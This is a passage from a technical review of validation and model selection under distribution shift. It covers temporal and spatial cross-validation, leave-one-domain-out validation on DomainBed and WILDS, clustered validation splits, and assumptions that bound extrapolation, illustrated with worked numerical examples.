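Random splitting lets a model train on data right up to the test period, so there is almost no training lag. But most validation rows have training rows from about the same time, so the validation gap is far too short. Cai and Ye's results suggest that random splitting succeeded because of the training data it kept, despite its poor validation data.

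*Beyond IID* (2026) further supports this explanation. It introduces a benchmark of 142 datasets, some ordered in time and some divided into groups such as hospitals. For the time-ordered datasets, it divides the training period into intervals, holds out each in turn and averages the predictions of the resulting models. Most of those models therefore train on the newest data. With this design, validation by time interval or group gave better average results than random validation, although the ranking of the models was the same. The paper still describes the best validation procedure for such data as an open question.

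Random splitting can also favor the wrong type of model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses second-by-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. The ranking of two model families reversed when the test data came from a later period instead of a random sample. Repeating the random split ten times did not reveal the problem, because the errors barely changed. Almost every test record had training records from moments before or after it, so each repetition tested the same easy task.

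### Matching gaps on a map

Ecologists face the same problem with spatial data. They measure a quantity such as plant biomass at a limited number of sites and predict it everywhere else. If the sites are clustered, a randomly held-out site usually has a training site nearby, but much of the map is far from any training site.

Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, proposed a way to make the gaps similar:

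1. For each place on the map, calculate the distance to the nearest labelled site.
2. Hold out one labelled site at a time and calculate its distance to the nearest remaining site.
3. If these distances are generally too short, drop the sites nearest to the held-out ones from the training data until the two distributions match.
4. Fit the model to the remaining sites in each round, predict the held-out site and combine the errors.

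The *spatial nndm cv* software documentation describes a safeguard that stops dropping sites once only a chosen minimum share of the data remains, even if the distances are still too short.

Suppose nine labelled sites lie along a road, at 1, 2, …, 9 km, and the analyst needs predictions at 11, 12 and 13 km. These three points are 2, 3 and 4 km from the nearest labelled site. The mismatch in the table is the Wasserstein distance between these distances and the corresponding distances in validation.

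| Validation split | Distance to nearest training site | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| One site at a time | Always 1 km | 2.00 km |
| Three blocks of three sites | 1 to 3 km | 1.22 km |
| Two blocks, 1–4 km and 5–9 km | 1 to 5 km | 0.44 km |
| One site at a time, dropping its neighbours | 2, 3 and 4 km, equally often | 0 |

The perfect match in the last row can require dropping most of the training sites. Testing the site at 5 km with a 4 km gap means dropping six other sites and training only on those at 1 and 9 km. The task also differs from the real one, because the held-out site lies between two training sites while the target lies beyond all of them.

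The original method fits a separate model for every held-out site, which is slow for large samples. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version with $k$ folds. This version first checks whether the labelled sites are clustered relative to the places on the map. If they are, it tries many ways of grouping nearby sites into folds and keeps the one with the smallest mismatch. If not, it uses random folds. With 4,000 strongly clustered sites, this version reduced computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

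Some researchers object that spatial cross-validation is too pessimistic. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wadoux and colleagues that found this problem even with some clustered samples. Holding out large blocks can force a model to predict much further from its training sites than the map requires. Linnenbrink and colleagues respond by basing the gap between training and validation sites on how far the model must predict from its training sites to make the map. They also agree that a properly randomized sample of the mapped area is a better test when one is available.

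Their simulations mostly support this reply. They created an artificial map of the Iberian Peninsula and drew 100 labelled sites in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered. Random folds estimated the error accurately for randomly placed sites but underestimated it for clustered ones. Ordinary spatial blocks usually overestimated the error. The matched folds were reasonably accurate for all five patterns, and the size of the mismatch explained at least 60% of the variation in how wrong the estimates were. In a second simulation, on biomass across Europe, the size of the mismatch explained only 28% of this variation, and the matched folds underestimated the error when the sites were strongly clustered.

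Linnenbrink and colleagues used the same model settings throughout, so these results are about estimating a map's accuracy. They leave the effect on tuning to future work. Their method also ignores the direction of each gap and may find no good match when the prediction area is separate from the sampled area, as it often is in extrapolation. An analyst who knows the direction of the shift should therefore use it as well as the distance.

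### How much recent data to validate on

A larger validation set gives a less noisy score, but the extra data usually come from further from the target domain. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) studies this trade-off for data that arrive in periods such as weeks or months.

Suppose each period provides one observation, and a model's expected loss changes by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next. If the analyst averages the losses over the latest $k$ periods, the error in estimating the current expected loss is at most roughly

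$$(k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The first term is the bias from old data, and the second is the noise from having few observations. Their sum is smallest when $k$ is about $(2\Delta)^{-2/3}$. The best window is about 14 periods if the loss can change by 0.01 per period, and about 63 if it can change by only 0.001. So when change is ten times slower, the window should be only about 4.6 times as long.

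Analysts seldom know $\Delta$, so Han and colleagues estimate the bias from the data. To compare two models, they calculate the average difference in loss over each possible window, with a margin for noise. They compare each window's average with those of all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins, the excess is evidence that the older data are biased. They choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. For more than two models, they run a knockout tournament.

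"Validating on Data Closer to the Target Domain" tested this on two real datasets. In the first, the candidate models estimated the weekly share of new machine-learning papers about deep learning, a share that changed slowly. In the second, they predicted the prices of flats in Dubai, where the market changed more abruptly from month to month.

| Validation window, in weeks or months | Error on paper topics (× 10⁻³) | Error on flat prices |
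|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Chosen by the method | 2.4 | 0.071 |

Long windows worked best for paper topics and short ones for flat prices. The adaptive method avoided the large errors of a badly chosen window, though it was not the best in either case. A fixed window of 16 did as well as the adaptive method on both datasets, but an analyst would not have known that in advance.

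Han and colleagues assume that the target is the current period and that some labelled data from it is already available. If the target lies $h$ periods in the future, the bias can be as large as $(h+k-1)\Delta$. The best window under this worst-case formula stays the same, but the error bound grows by $h\Delta$. No choice of window removes that extra term, and comparing windows of past data cannot detect it. A very short window is closer to the target, but its noisier estimates make it easier for one of many candidates to be selected by luck.

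The method's basic guarantee for comparing two models covers covariate shift if the loss is bounded. A sharper guarantee for regression does not, because it applies only when the input distribution stays the same and the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes.

### When refitting changes the best choice

After validation, analysts often refit the model with the chosen setting on all the labelled data, as in forward cross-validation. But the best setting for the smaller training set may not be the best for the full one.

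The polynomial example shows how this can happen. With all 100 points, replacing the line with the quadratic removes three times as much squared bias as it adds variance. Suppose the analyst holds out the part of the range nearest the target and trains on a share $s$ of it. The ratio of squared bias removed to variance added then becomes

$$3s^5.$$

Four of the five powers of $s$ arise because a curve looks straighter over a shorter range, and the fifth because there are fewer points to estimate the curvature from. Holding out a tenth of the range lowers the ratio to 1.8, so the quadratic still does better on average, but holding out a quarter lowers it to 0.7, and the line does better. If the analyst then refits the line on all 100 points, its expected squared error at the target is 2.7 times the quadratic's.

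With a quarter of the range held out, the line has the lower expected error at every input, including the target, so the validation data are not the cause of the problem. Widening the gap between training and validation by discarding more training data would make the problem worse. Linnenbrink and colleagues found a related problem when they estimated map accuracy. For clustered sites, two folds gave the best match in distance but overestimated the error, probably because each model trained on only about half the data. They recommend four or five folds in such cases, even if the distances match less well.

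Refitting on all the data also leaves no held-out data for deciding when to stop training. The analyst can reuse the number of passes through the data that worked best in validation, but if a quarter of the data was held out, the same number of passes over the full set means a third more updates to the model.

Keeping the validated model avoids these problems but doesn't use the held-out data for training. This may explain part of the usual split's disadvantage in Cai and Ye's experiments, since they describe no refit on the validation data. A refit would have given every model access to the newest rows. For conventional models, *Beyond IID* instead averages the models fitted in the different rounds of cross-validation. Together they use all the data, though each one trains on only part of it.

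An analyst who refits the chosen model on the full set can repeat the selection with held-out parts of different sizes to see whether the preferred model changes. In the polynomial example, the line does best on average when half or a quarter of the range is held out, and the quadratic does best when only a tenth is. If the preferred model becomes more flexible as the training set grows, the best model for the full set may be more flexible still.

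## When the target is unknown: holding out whole domains

An analyst who knows nothing about the target, not even the direction of the shift, can still hold out whole source domains, such as hospitals, camera locations or visual styles. The analyst hopes that candidate models robust to one change of domain will be robust to the next. Researchers call prediction in an unseen domain "domain generalization".

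Holding out whole domains is a weaker basis for choosing a model than near-target validation. High-priced sales are closer than other sales to a target at even higher prices, but a held-out hospital may be no closer to a new hospital than the training hospitals are.

### What leaving out a domain measures

Leave-one-domain-out validation works like K-fold cross-validation, with a whole domain in place of each fold. With $m$ source domains, the analyst fits each candidate $m$ times, leaving out a different domain $e$ each time, and averages the errors on the omitted domains:

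$$\widehat R_{\mathrm{LODO}}(\lambda)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\widehat R_e\big(f_\lambda^{(-e)}\big).$$

The analyst keeps the candidate with the lowest average error and refits it on all $m$ domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) points out that this strategy assumes the source and target domains come from a common distribution over domains. If they do, the average error estimates the expected error on a new domain of a model trained on $m-1$ domains.

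The precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of domains, however many images or patients each one contains. Suppose candidate A is on average 0.5 percentage points more accurate than candidate B across all hospitals, but the difference varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the differences are normally distributed and independent, the average over three source hospitals will put A ahead only about 67% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 43 hospitals. Even then, A would be less accurate than B in about 40% of new hospitals, because the score only shows which candidate is better on average.

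### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark with seven image-classification datasets and fourteen training methods. They used each domain in turn as the target and trained on the others with 20 random settings of the tuning parameters. They chose among the 20 in three ways: by validation on a random fifth of each source domain, by leave-one-domain-out validation, and by an oracle with labelled target data. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

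The table shows target accuracy (%) for ordinary training, which minimizes average error over all the source data. The last column is calculated from the results for each dataset.

| Selection rule | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random validation | 66.6 | 51.5 | 69.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 57.8 | 70.5 |

Random validation did better than leaving out domains, which surprised many who expected a shifted validation set to be more realistic. Excluding Colored MNIST reduces the difference from 3.4 points to 1.5. This artificial dataset does not meet the definition of covariate shift, because the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Without it, random validation still had the higher average for 13 of the 14 training methods and was almost tied for the other.

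Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes a training method for new domains also specify how to choose its settings. They did not conclude that random validation is the right way to choose. The oracle's lead of about two points shows that better settings were available, and it may understate what was possible, because they applied the oracle only to the final version of each network.

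The benchmark's figures may still be somewhat optimistic. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers could have used earlier results on the target domain to decide which range of settings to search. Every selection rule would then look better than it would on a new problem, because the search would already exclude the worst settings.

### Separate shifted validation sets in WILDS

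For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice and gave them separate validation data from outside the training distribution. Some of these shifts have a known direction. For satellite images, they trained on the years before 2013, validated on 2013 to 2015 and tested on 2016 onwards, which is near-target validation. Other shifts, such as a change of hospital, are between domains with no natural order.

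The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on the fifth, which they chose because its images looked the most distinctive. They compared ordinary training with three methods designed for changes of domain. CORAL makes the average features and their correlations similar across domains, IRM looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, and Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. The accuracies, averaged over ten random seeds, were:

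| Training method | Random validation | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |

Accuracy at the validation hospital predicted accuracy at the test hospital better than random validation did, but it was still too high. It was also a poor basis for choosing a method. Of the four methods, ordinary training had the lowest accuracy at the validation hospital but the highest at the test hospital. The methods differed by at most 1.3 points at the validation hospital and by up to 10.8 points at the test hospital.

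Much of this variation came from the random seed. Networks with identical settings differed far more in performance at the test hospital than at the validation hospital, so a single run could easily be misleading about a method. Koh and colleagues still got better test results by choosing settings and stopping times on the fourth hospital than by random validation. A shifted validation set can therefore be more useful than a random one for choosing models, yet still not reveal large differences between them.

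More domains do not necessarily solve the problem. Another WILDS dataset, iWildCam, has photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, over 200 of them in the training set. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam and warned that this could make it hard to develop models. They also found that the best settings for one performance measure were not the best for another, so the analyst needs a separate selection for each.

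### When every candidate scores 100%

Validation on a random split sometimes fails to rank models. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) studied transformers, a type of neural network, on tasks that convert one sequence of symbols into another. The test inputs were longer than the training inputs or combined familiar parts in new ways. The rules linking input to output stayed the same, so these tasks are closer to pure covariate shift than most image benchmarks are.

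One dataset, COGS, asks for the logical form of an English sentence. Another, PCFG, asks the model to carry out list operations such as copying and reversing. Csordás and colleagues trained three versions of the same network that differed only in how they scaled the numbers representing words and their positions:

| Scaling | COGS, random validation | COGS, new combinations | PCFG, random validation | PCFG, longer inputs |
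|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger word values | 100% | 78% | 92% | 47% |
| None | 100% | 62% | 97% | 63% |
| Smaller position values | 100% | 80% | 96% | 65% |

On COGS, random validation cannot distinguish a network that gets 62% of the new combinations right from one that gets 80%. More validation data of the same kind would not help, because all three networks already have the maximum validation score. On PCFG, random validation identified the worst version but could not separate the other two.

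A tied score also causes trouble when it determines how long to train. The original COGS study stopped training once the score on random validation data had not improved for five checks in a row, and its network got 35% of the new combinations right. When Csordás and colleagues changed only the early stopping in the original code, by switching it off, accuracy rose to 65%. With their other changes, it reached 81%. The networks kept getting better at new combinations long after their validation scores had levelled off.

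Csordás and colleagues had to use the test data to discover this, because COGS had no other shifted data. They recommend that future datasets include both a shifted validation set and a harder shifted test set, so that success on one does not guarantee success on the other. This is easy when the shift is in length. A developer could train on short sequences, validate on longer ones and test on the longest, which amounts to near-target validation. New combinations can't be ordered this way, so Csordás and colleagues suggest developing models on some datasets and testing them on others that pose the same kind of problem.

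### Creating a shift artificially

An analyst with a single source domain has no second domain to hold out. For this case, *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) alters the validation images instead. It draws on 76 image transformations in ten groups and applies one random transformation from each group to every validation image, which makes the set ten times as large.

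They trained over 4,500 networks and used both the altered and the original validation images to choose among several methods. Choosing with the altered images improved target accuracy by a relative 15.4% on average, and the chosen networks reached more than 98% of the accuracy an oracle would have achieved. The improvement was just 1.6% when they used the two validation sets to choose only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and 3.9% when they chose only a setting that controls how much the network relies on an object's outline instead of its surface texture.

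The large gain probably depends on the candidate models, many of which differed in how much they used outlines. The transformations mostly alter texture and colour while leaving the object recognizable. The targets included sketches and cartoons, where outlines also matter more than texture. The artificial shift therefore tested a property that was important under the real shift, even though Efthymiadis and colleagues chose the transformations without reference to any target.

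The candidate models must also not have seen the transformations in training. One existing method had trained with some of them, and its validation score was too high. Efthymiadis and colleagues avoid this in their method by training with half of the groups of transformations, validating with the other half, and then swapping the two.

### Splitting the data by cluster

Domain labels may be missing, or they may describe the shift badly. Slides from the same hospital may be stained differently, and photos from the same camera location may show different weather. Napoli and White therefore ignore the labels and look for the split that makes the training and validation data as different as possible.

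They justify this with distributionally robust optimization, which means choosing the candidate with the best performance in the worst case. If $V$ is the validation part of a split and $\mathcal Q$ is the set of allowed splits, the ideal choice is

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{(T,V)\in\mathcal Q} R_V(f_\lambda),$$

where $f_\lambda$ is the model with setting $\lambda$, trained on the other part, $T$. Solving this directly would mean retraining the candidates on many splits. Napoli and White use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two parts' average features, as a substitute for the validation error and find a single split that maximizes it.

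This turns out to be a familiar clustering problem. Let $\mathrm{SS}$ be the sum of squared distances from each point in a set to the set's mean, measured in the kernel's feature space. If the two parts have $n_T$ and $n_V$ points and means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_V$, then

$$\mathrm{SS}(\text{all})=\mathrm{SS}(T)+\mathrm{SS}(V)+\frac{n_Tn_V}{n_T+n_V}\,\|\mu_T-\mu_V\|^2.$$

The left side does not depend on the split, and the analyst fixes the sizes of the two parts in advance. Increasing the distance between the means must therefore reduce the spread within the parts by a corresponding amount. K-means clustering with $k=2$ finds two groups with the least internal spread, and the version that uses a kernel is called kernel k-means.

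The points 0, 1, 4 and 5 have a total sum of squares of 17 around their mean. Splitting them into {0, 1} and {4, 5} leaves a sum of squares of 1 within the parts, and the part means are 4 apart. Splitting them into {0, 4} and {1, 5} leaves 16 within the parts, and the means are 1 apart.

### Constraints on the clusters

Unconstrained clustering could put all the dog photographs in the training set and all the horse photographs in the validation set. Napoli and White require the validation set to contain the same fraction of every class, a fifth in their experiments. They can also require the same fraction of every combination of class and domain, so that every domain remains in the training data.

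The algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes the distance from each point to the two cluster centres, then assigns the points to clusters to minimize the total distance while keeping the fractions correct. The second step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. The spread within the clusters never increases, so the algorithm always stops, but the split it finds may be only locally optimal.

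The constraints limit how different the two parts can be, especially with many classes. In a test on humpback whale recordings, Napoli and White increased the number of artificial classes from 1 to 500, and the MMD between training and validation data fell from 0.22 to 0.13. They suggest a limit of about 100 classes in that case, because with more classes the split was no longer more extreme than the shift to the target.

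The method does not use the target, so the shift it produces can be larger than the real one or in the wrong direction. An analyst with some idea of what will change can reduce this risk by clustering on the relevant features. Napoli and White suggest colour for stained tissue, image backgrounds for wildlife cameras and microphone characteristics for sound recordings.

### What the clustered splits achieved

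Napoli and White tested the method on six datasets and trained 5,160 models. Three of the tests used CORAL, and the other three used an adversarial domain adaptation method, which also trains on unlabelled target data. They compared clustered splits with random splits, with leaving out a domain, and with random splits in which they mixed pairs of validation examples together.

They also checked whether clustering helped only by changing the training data. For each kind of split, they kept the training data and let an oracle choose the settings. The table shows average accuracy on the target domains, and its last column is the difference between the other two.

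| Split | Chosen on the validation part | Chosen by the oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 80.1 | 5.4 |
| Random, with mixed examples | 75.2 | 79.9 | 4.7 |
| One domain left out | 75.6 | 76.9 | 1.3 |
| Clusters, linear kernel | 77.7 | 80.4 | 2.7 |
| Clusters, Gaussian kernel | 77.0 | 80.2 | 3.2 |

Clustering improved accuracy by two to three points over random validation and was better on all six datasets. With the oracle, clustered and random training sets gave almost the same results, so the improvement came from better model selection rather than better training data.

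The comparison with leaving out a domain is less clear. Napoli and White say the difference between the two approaches was within the margin of error. The linear kernel's lead came mostly from two datasets, where it was more than five points better, but it was slightly worse on two others.

The oracle column also suggests that leaving out a domain was a better selection rule than its final accuracy implies. The models it chose scored 1.3 points below those chosen by an oracle with the same training data, the smallest difference in the table. Its disadvantage was having less training data, because Napoli and White did not refit the selected models on the omitted domain before evaluating them. This comparison is rough because the oracle did not always find the best model. On two datasets, the models chosen by leaving out a domain were slightly better than the oracle's.

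Napoli and White suggest that training on fewer domains may also explain why leaving out domains did badly in DomainBed. That explanation is incomplete, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained the final models on all the source domains with the chosen settings. A setting chosen using fewer domains might still suit the full set less well, but neither study isolates that effect.

Napoli and White also report that splits with a larger MMD tended to give better target accuracy. The correlation was positive on five of the six datasets, but each correlation is based on only five kinds of split. A larger shift is also not always better. With the domain constraint added, the Gaussian kernel gave almost twice the MMD of the linear kernel but slightly lower accuracy on the tumour data, where the pattern was otherwise clearest.

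### A rule fixed in advance

Napoli and White chose datasets and training methods with a large gap between random and oracle selection, because a better selection rule can show an advantage only where such a gap exists. Their results therefore do not show how much an analyst would gain on a typical problem. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (November 2026), Veet Zaveri designed a rule on some datasets, then tested it unchanged on others.

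Zaveri compared 64 settings for each target. He first measured the target accuracy of all 64 on eight development tasks and used the results to design a rule with two steps:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest accuracy in random validation.
2. Among these, choose the one with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation across the left-out source domains.

The second step favours settings with consistent accuracy across domains. A setting with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% on three left-out domains has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so it scores 61.8. A setting with 69%, 68% and 67% scores 67.2 and wins, despite its lower mean of 68.

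Zaveri then applied the rule to 14 new targets and compared the models it chose with those chosen by random validation. Four targets were wildlife camera locations from the TerraIncognita dataset. The other ten were car models from the SVIRO dataset, where the task is to recognize what is on the back seat. He measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Mean change | Better | Worse |
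|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.44 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.25 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, with equal weight | +0.10 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.69 to +0.96 points, so the rule may have helped or harmed slightly. Weighting targets equally instead of datasets would change the average to −0.05. Five successes and nine failures could also easily occur by chance if the rule made no difference.

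All 14 choices had a better robustness score on the source domains than the winners of random validation, but only five had higher accuracy on the target. The better source scores are not surprising, because the rule picks the highest score from a shortlist that always includes the winner of random validation.

Earlier results from the same study are consistent with this. On one image dataset and one set of product reviews, Zaveri chose settings using the average of the mean accuracy over the left-out domains and the accuracy on the worst of them. Compared with random validation, this changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on the images, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by −0.34 points on the reviews, a small but clearer loss.

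### How much depends on the random seed

Zaveri trained every selected setting with five random seeds. For a typical setting, the standard deviation of target accuracy across seeds was 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, the new rule's choice was better with some seeds and worse with others.

If the seeds were independent, the average difference between two settings over five seeds would have a standard error of about 1.4 points on TerraIncognita and 0.7 on SVIRO. Ten of the 14 differences are smaller than that, so the counts of better and worse targets provide little evidence about individual targets. The largest differences, such as a gain of 2.7 points at one camera and a loss of 4.3 for one car model, are harder to attribute to seed variation alone.

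Zaveri offers four possible explanations for the lack of improvement, none of which he tested:

- The differences between the source domains may not resemble the change to the target.
- Each validation model trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so it may favour different settings.
- A penalty for variation between domains may respond to noise, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes this worse.
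- A score can separate good settings from bad ones and still rank the best few wrongly.

The development tasks give some support to the last explanation. On the four from the Office-Home dataset, mean accuracy over left-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.98 with target accuracy, compared with 0.94 for random validation. On the four from VLCS, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.81, respectively. Over all eight tasks, the setting chosen by random validation was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64, while the one chosen by the left-out mean was 2.1 points below. So even with fairly strong correlations, the top-ranked settings had some avoidable error.

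In the 14 new tasks, the rule did worst when it chose settings that random validation had ranked low. Choices from ranks 2 to 8 were better on five targets and worse on three, while choices from ranks 9 to 16 were worse on all six. A shorter shortlist would exclude the low-ranked settings, but when Zaveri later tried shortlists of two, four and eight on all four datasets, the average change was negative each time. He noticed the pattern in the ranks only after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence for any new rule.

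### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies seem to disagree, but they did not test the same thing:

| | Napoli and White | Zaveri |
|---|---|---|
| Main validation data | A cluster with some of every class | Whole domains, one at a time |
| Use of random validation | Comparison only | Comparison, and choice of the shortlist |
| Training method | Methods that align features across domains | Ordinary supervised training |
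| Settings compared | 10 per search | 64 per target |
| Data for the final model | Training part of the split | All source data |
| Choice of test datasets | Large gap between random and oracle selection | Not used to design the rule |

Napoli and White's results are compatible with Zaveri's where the two studies come closest to testing the same idea. In Napoli and White's experiments, leaving out a domain improved accuracy by 0.9 points over random validation, with a standard error of about 1.1. Zaveri's interval includes both a gain of that size and no gain. The clearer improvement in Napoli and White's study came from clustering, which Zaveri did not test.

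The studies also differed in how much a selection rule could improve on random validation. Random validation fell 5.4 points short of the oracle in Napoli and White's experiments but only 0.9 points short of the best available setting on Zaveri's development tasks. On SVIRO, which supplied ten of Zaveri's 14 targets, Napoli and White found a gap of one point. The rule may therefore have had little to gain on Zaveri's targets, though he did not measure the best possible choice for them.

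The type of tuning parameter probably explains part of this difference. Zaveri varied general training settings, such as learning rate and regularization strength, which affect accuracy both inside and outside the source domains. Napoli and White used methods with settings that control how strongly the network removes differences between domains. Random validation may reveal little about such settings because they mainly help in a new domain. Efthymiadis and colleagues found the same pattern, with shifted validation helping more to tune the use of outlines than to tune the learning rate.

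Clustering also avoids one of the problems on Zaveri's list because it can keep some data from every domain in the training set, which makes the validation models more like the final model. This is only a possible advantage, since Napoli and White did not refit their models and neither study compared clusters with whole domains under equal conditions.

A direct comparison would use both kinds of split to choose from the same candidates, refit each chosen model on all the source data, and include settings that control how the model handles differences between domains. It would also need more targets. Zaveri's interval was about 1.6 points wide with 14 targets, so halving its width would take roughly 56 similar ones.

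## What no validation set short of the target can settle

Random folds, weighted points, near-target data and held-out hospitals all test the candidate models at inputs with recorded outcomes. If the target lies elsewhere, two possible relationships between input and outcome can agree at every labelled input but differ at the target, and no selection method can choose correctly under both.

Take two fixed models, $f$ and $g$, whose predictions differ at a target input $x_T$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be two possible true functions that are equal wherever there are labels, with $\mu_1(x_T)=f(x_T)$ and $\mu_2(x_T)=g(x_T)$. The labelled data have the same distribution under both, and so do any unlabelled target inputs. A selection rule that uses only these data therefore picks $f$ with the same probability, $p$, under both. The rule is wrong with probability $1-p$ if $\mu_1$ is true and with probability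 $p$ if $\mu_2$ is true. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so in the worse case the rule does no better than a coin toss, however much labelled data it has from the same region.

The polynomial example shows how little has to change. The analyst trains a straight line and a cubic on $[-1,1]$, validates at 1.2 and predicts at 1.5, where the true value is 2.61. At 1.5 the line predicts 1.5 on average, with a variance of 0.08, and the cubic predicts 2.61 on average, with a variance of 3.17. If the true value there were $v$ instead, the cubic would have the lower expected squared error when

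$$(v-2.61)^2+3.17 < (v-1.5)^2+0.08,$$

which means $v$ above about 3.45. Adding $10(x-1.2)^2$ to the true curve beyond 1.2 raises its value at 1.5 to 3.51. The new curve has no jump in height or slope, and it matches the old one everywhere up to 1.2. No observation in that range can rule it out, however many the analyst collects.

The value of the source data therefore depends on what the analyst assumes. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) describes the two extremes. If the true function has a known form with a few unknown coefficients, every source point helps estimate them. If the analyst assumes only that the function is smooth, and the source and target supports do not overlap, source points have little or no value.

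### Limits on the slope

Between these extremes, an analyst can assume that the function behaves no more wildly outside the data than inside. Pfister and Bühlmann turn this into upper and lower limits. In the simplest version, with one input and data up to an edge $b$, the slope beyond $b$ stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside the data, $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$. Then for $x>b$,

$$\mu(b)+m_{\min}(x-b)\;\le\;\mu(x)\;\le\;\mu(b)+m_{\max}(x-b).$$

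Suppose the analyst in the polynomial example knew the true curve exactly up to 1.2, where its height is 1.84. Its slope up to that point has ranged from −0.16 to 2.39. If the slope stays within that range, the curve's height at 1.5 will be between 1.79 and 2.56. That whole interval is below 3.45, so the line is the better choice.

The true value, 2.61, is just above the upper limit. The slope keeps rising beyond 1.2, so the assumption is false, although it still leads to the right choice. Pfister and Bühlmann also allow limits on higher derivatives. The second derivative of this curve is 1.16 everywhere, so the upper and lower limits based on it are both exactly 2.61. But the second derivative is harder to estimate than the slope. A quadratic fitted to the 100 training points would estimate it with a standard error of 0.67.

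For a single prediction, Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the two limits has the smallest worst-case squared error. They also use the gap between the limits, divided by the typical size of the noise, as a warning score. In the polynomial example the score is 0.77, so the uncertainty from extrapolating is a little smaller than the noise in one outcome. In their simulations, they could use this score to accept about three quarters of the test points before errors began to rise sharply, compared with about half using distance to the nearest data point. Some distant points are easy to predict because the function barely changes in their direction.

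They tested the extrapolation limits on two real datasets, one of tree measurements and one of shellfish. They sorted each dataset by a predictor, cut it into eight parts and predicted each part from the others, using intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. Standard intervals contained too few outcomes on some parts. Intervals widened by the limits avoided this but were sometimes too wide.

This applies near-target validation to the assumption itself, and it has the same weakness. Finding that the slopes stayed in range beyond earlier edges is encouraging, but it cannot show that they will stay in range beyond the last edge. Pfister and Bühlmann call the condition "uncheckable".

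Instead of committing to one limit, an analyst can calculate how steep the function would have to be to reverse the choice. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating the effects of treatments that some kinds of people never received. It bounds each unobserved value using a nearby observed value and an assumed maximum rate of change, which the analyst can vary. In the polynomial example, the value at 1.5 passes 3.45 only if the average slope between 1.2 and 1.5 exceeds about 5.3, more than twice the steepest slope in the data. A subject expert may be able to judge whether a slope that steep is plausible.

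Predictions further from the data can also need stronger assumptions. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) concerns studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the exam mark that earns a scholarship. Continuity is enough to estimate the effect at the cutoff. Differentiability allows predictions slightly away from it, and predictions further out need the effect to be roughly linear. Presenting results by assumption lets readers see which conclusions depend on which one.

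### Noise that reaches past the edge

Sometimes the noise itself carries information from beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare two models:

$$Y=g(X)+\eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y=g(X+\eta).$$

The first model adds the noise $\eta$ to the outcome, while the second adds it to the input before applying the curve $g$. Suppose the largest training input is 2 and the noise ranges from $-2$ to 2. Under the second model, some outcomes recorded at $X=2$ are values of $g$ at points up to 4, so the data already contain evidence about the curve beyond the largest training input.

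To use this evidence, a method has to fit the whole distribution of outcomes at each input, as engression does with a neural network. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers $g$ up to the largest training input plus the largest value of the noise. The main conditions are that the second model is right and that $g$ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Under the first model, the values of $g$ beyond the data remain undetermined even if we know that $g$ always rises, as in the polynomial example.

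The second model predicts that every quantile of the outcome is the median curve shifted sideways, which an analyst can check within the data. For example, if the 90th percentile of the noise is 1, the 90th percentile of the outcome at $X=0.5$ should equal the median at $X=1.5$. A clear mismatch would count against the model, while a good match would support it without proving that the high outcomes at $X=2$ come from further along the same curve.

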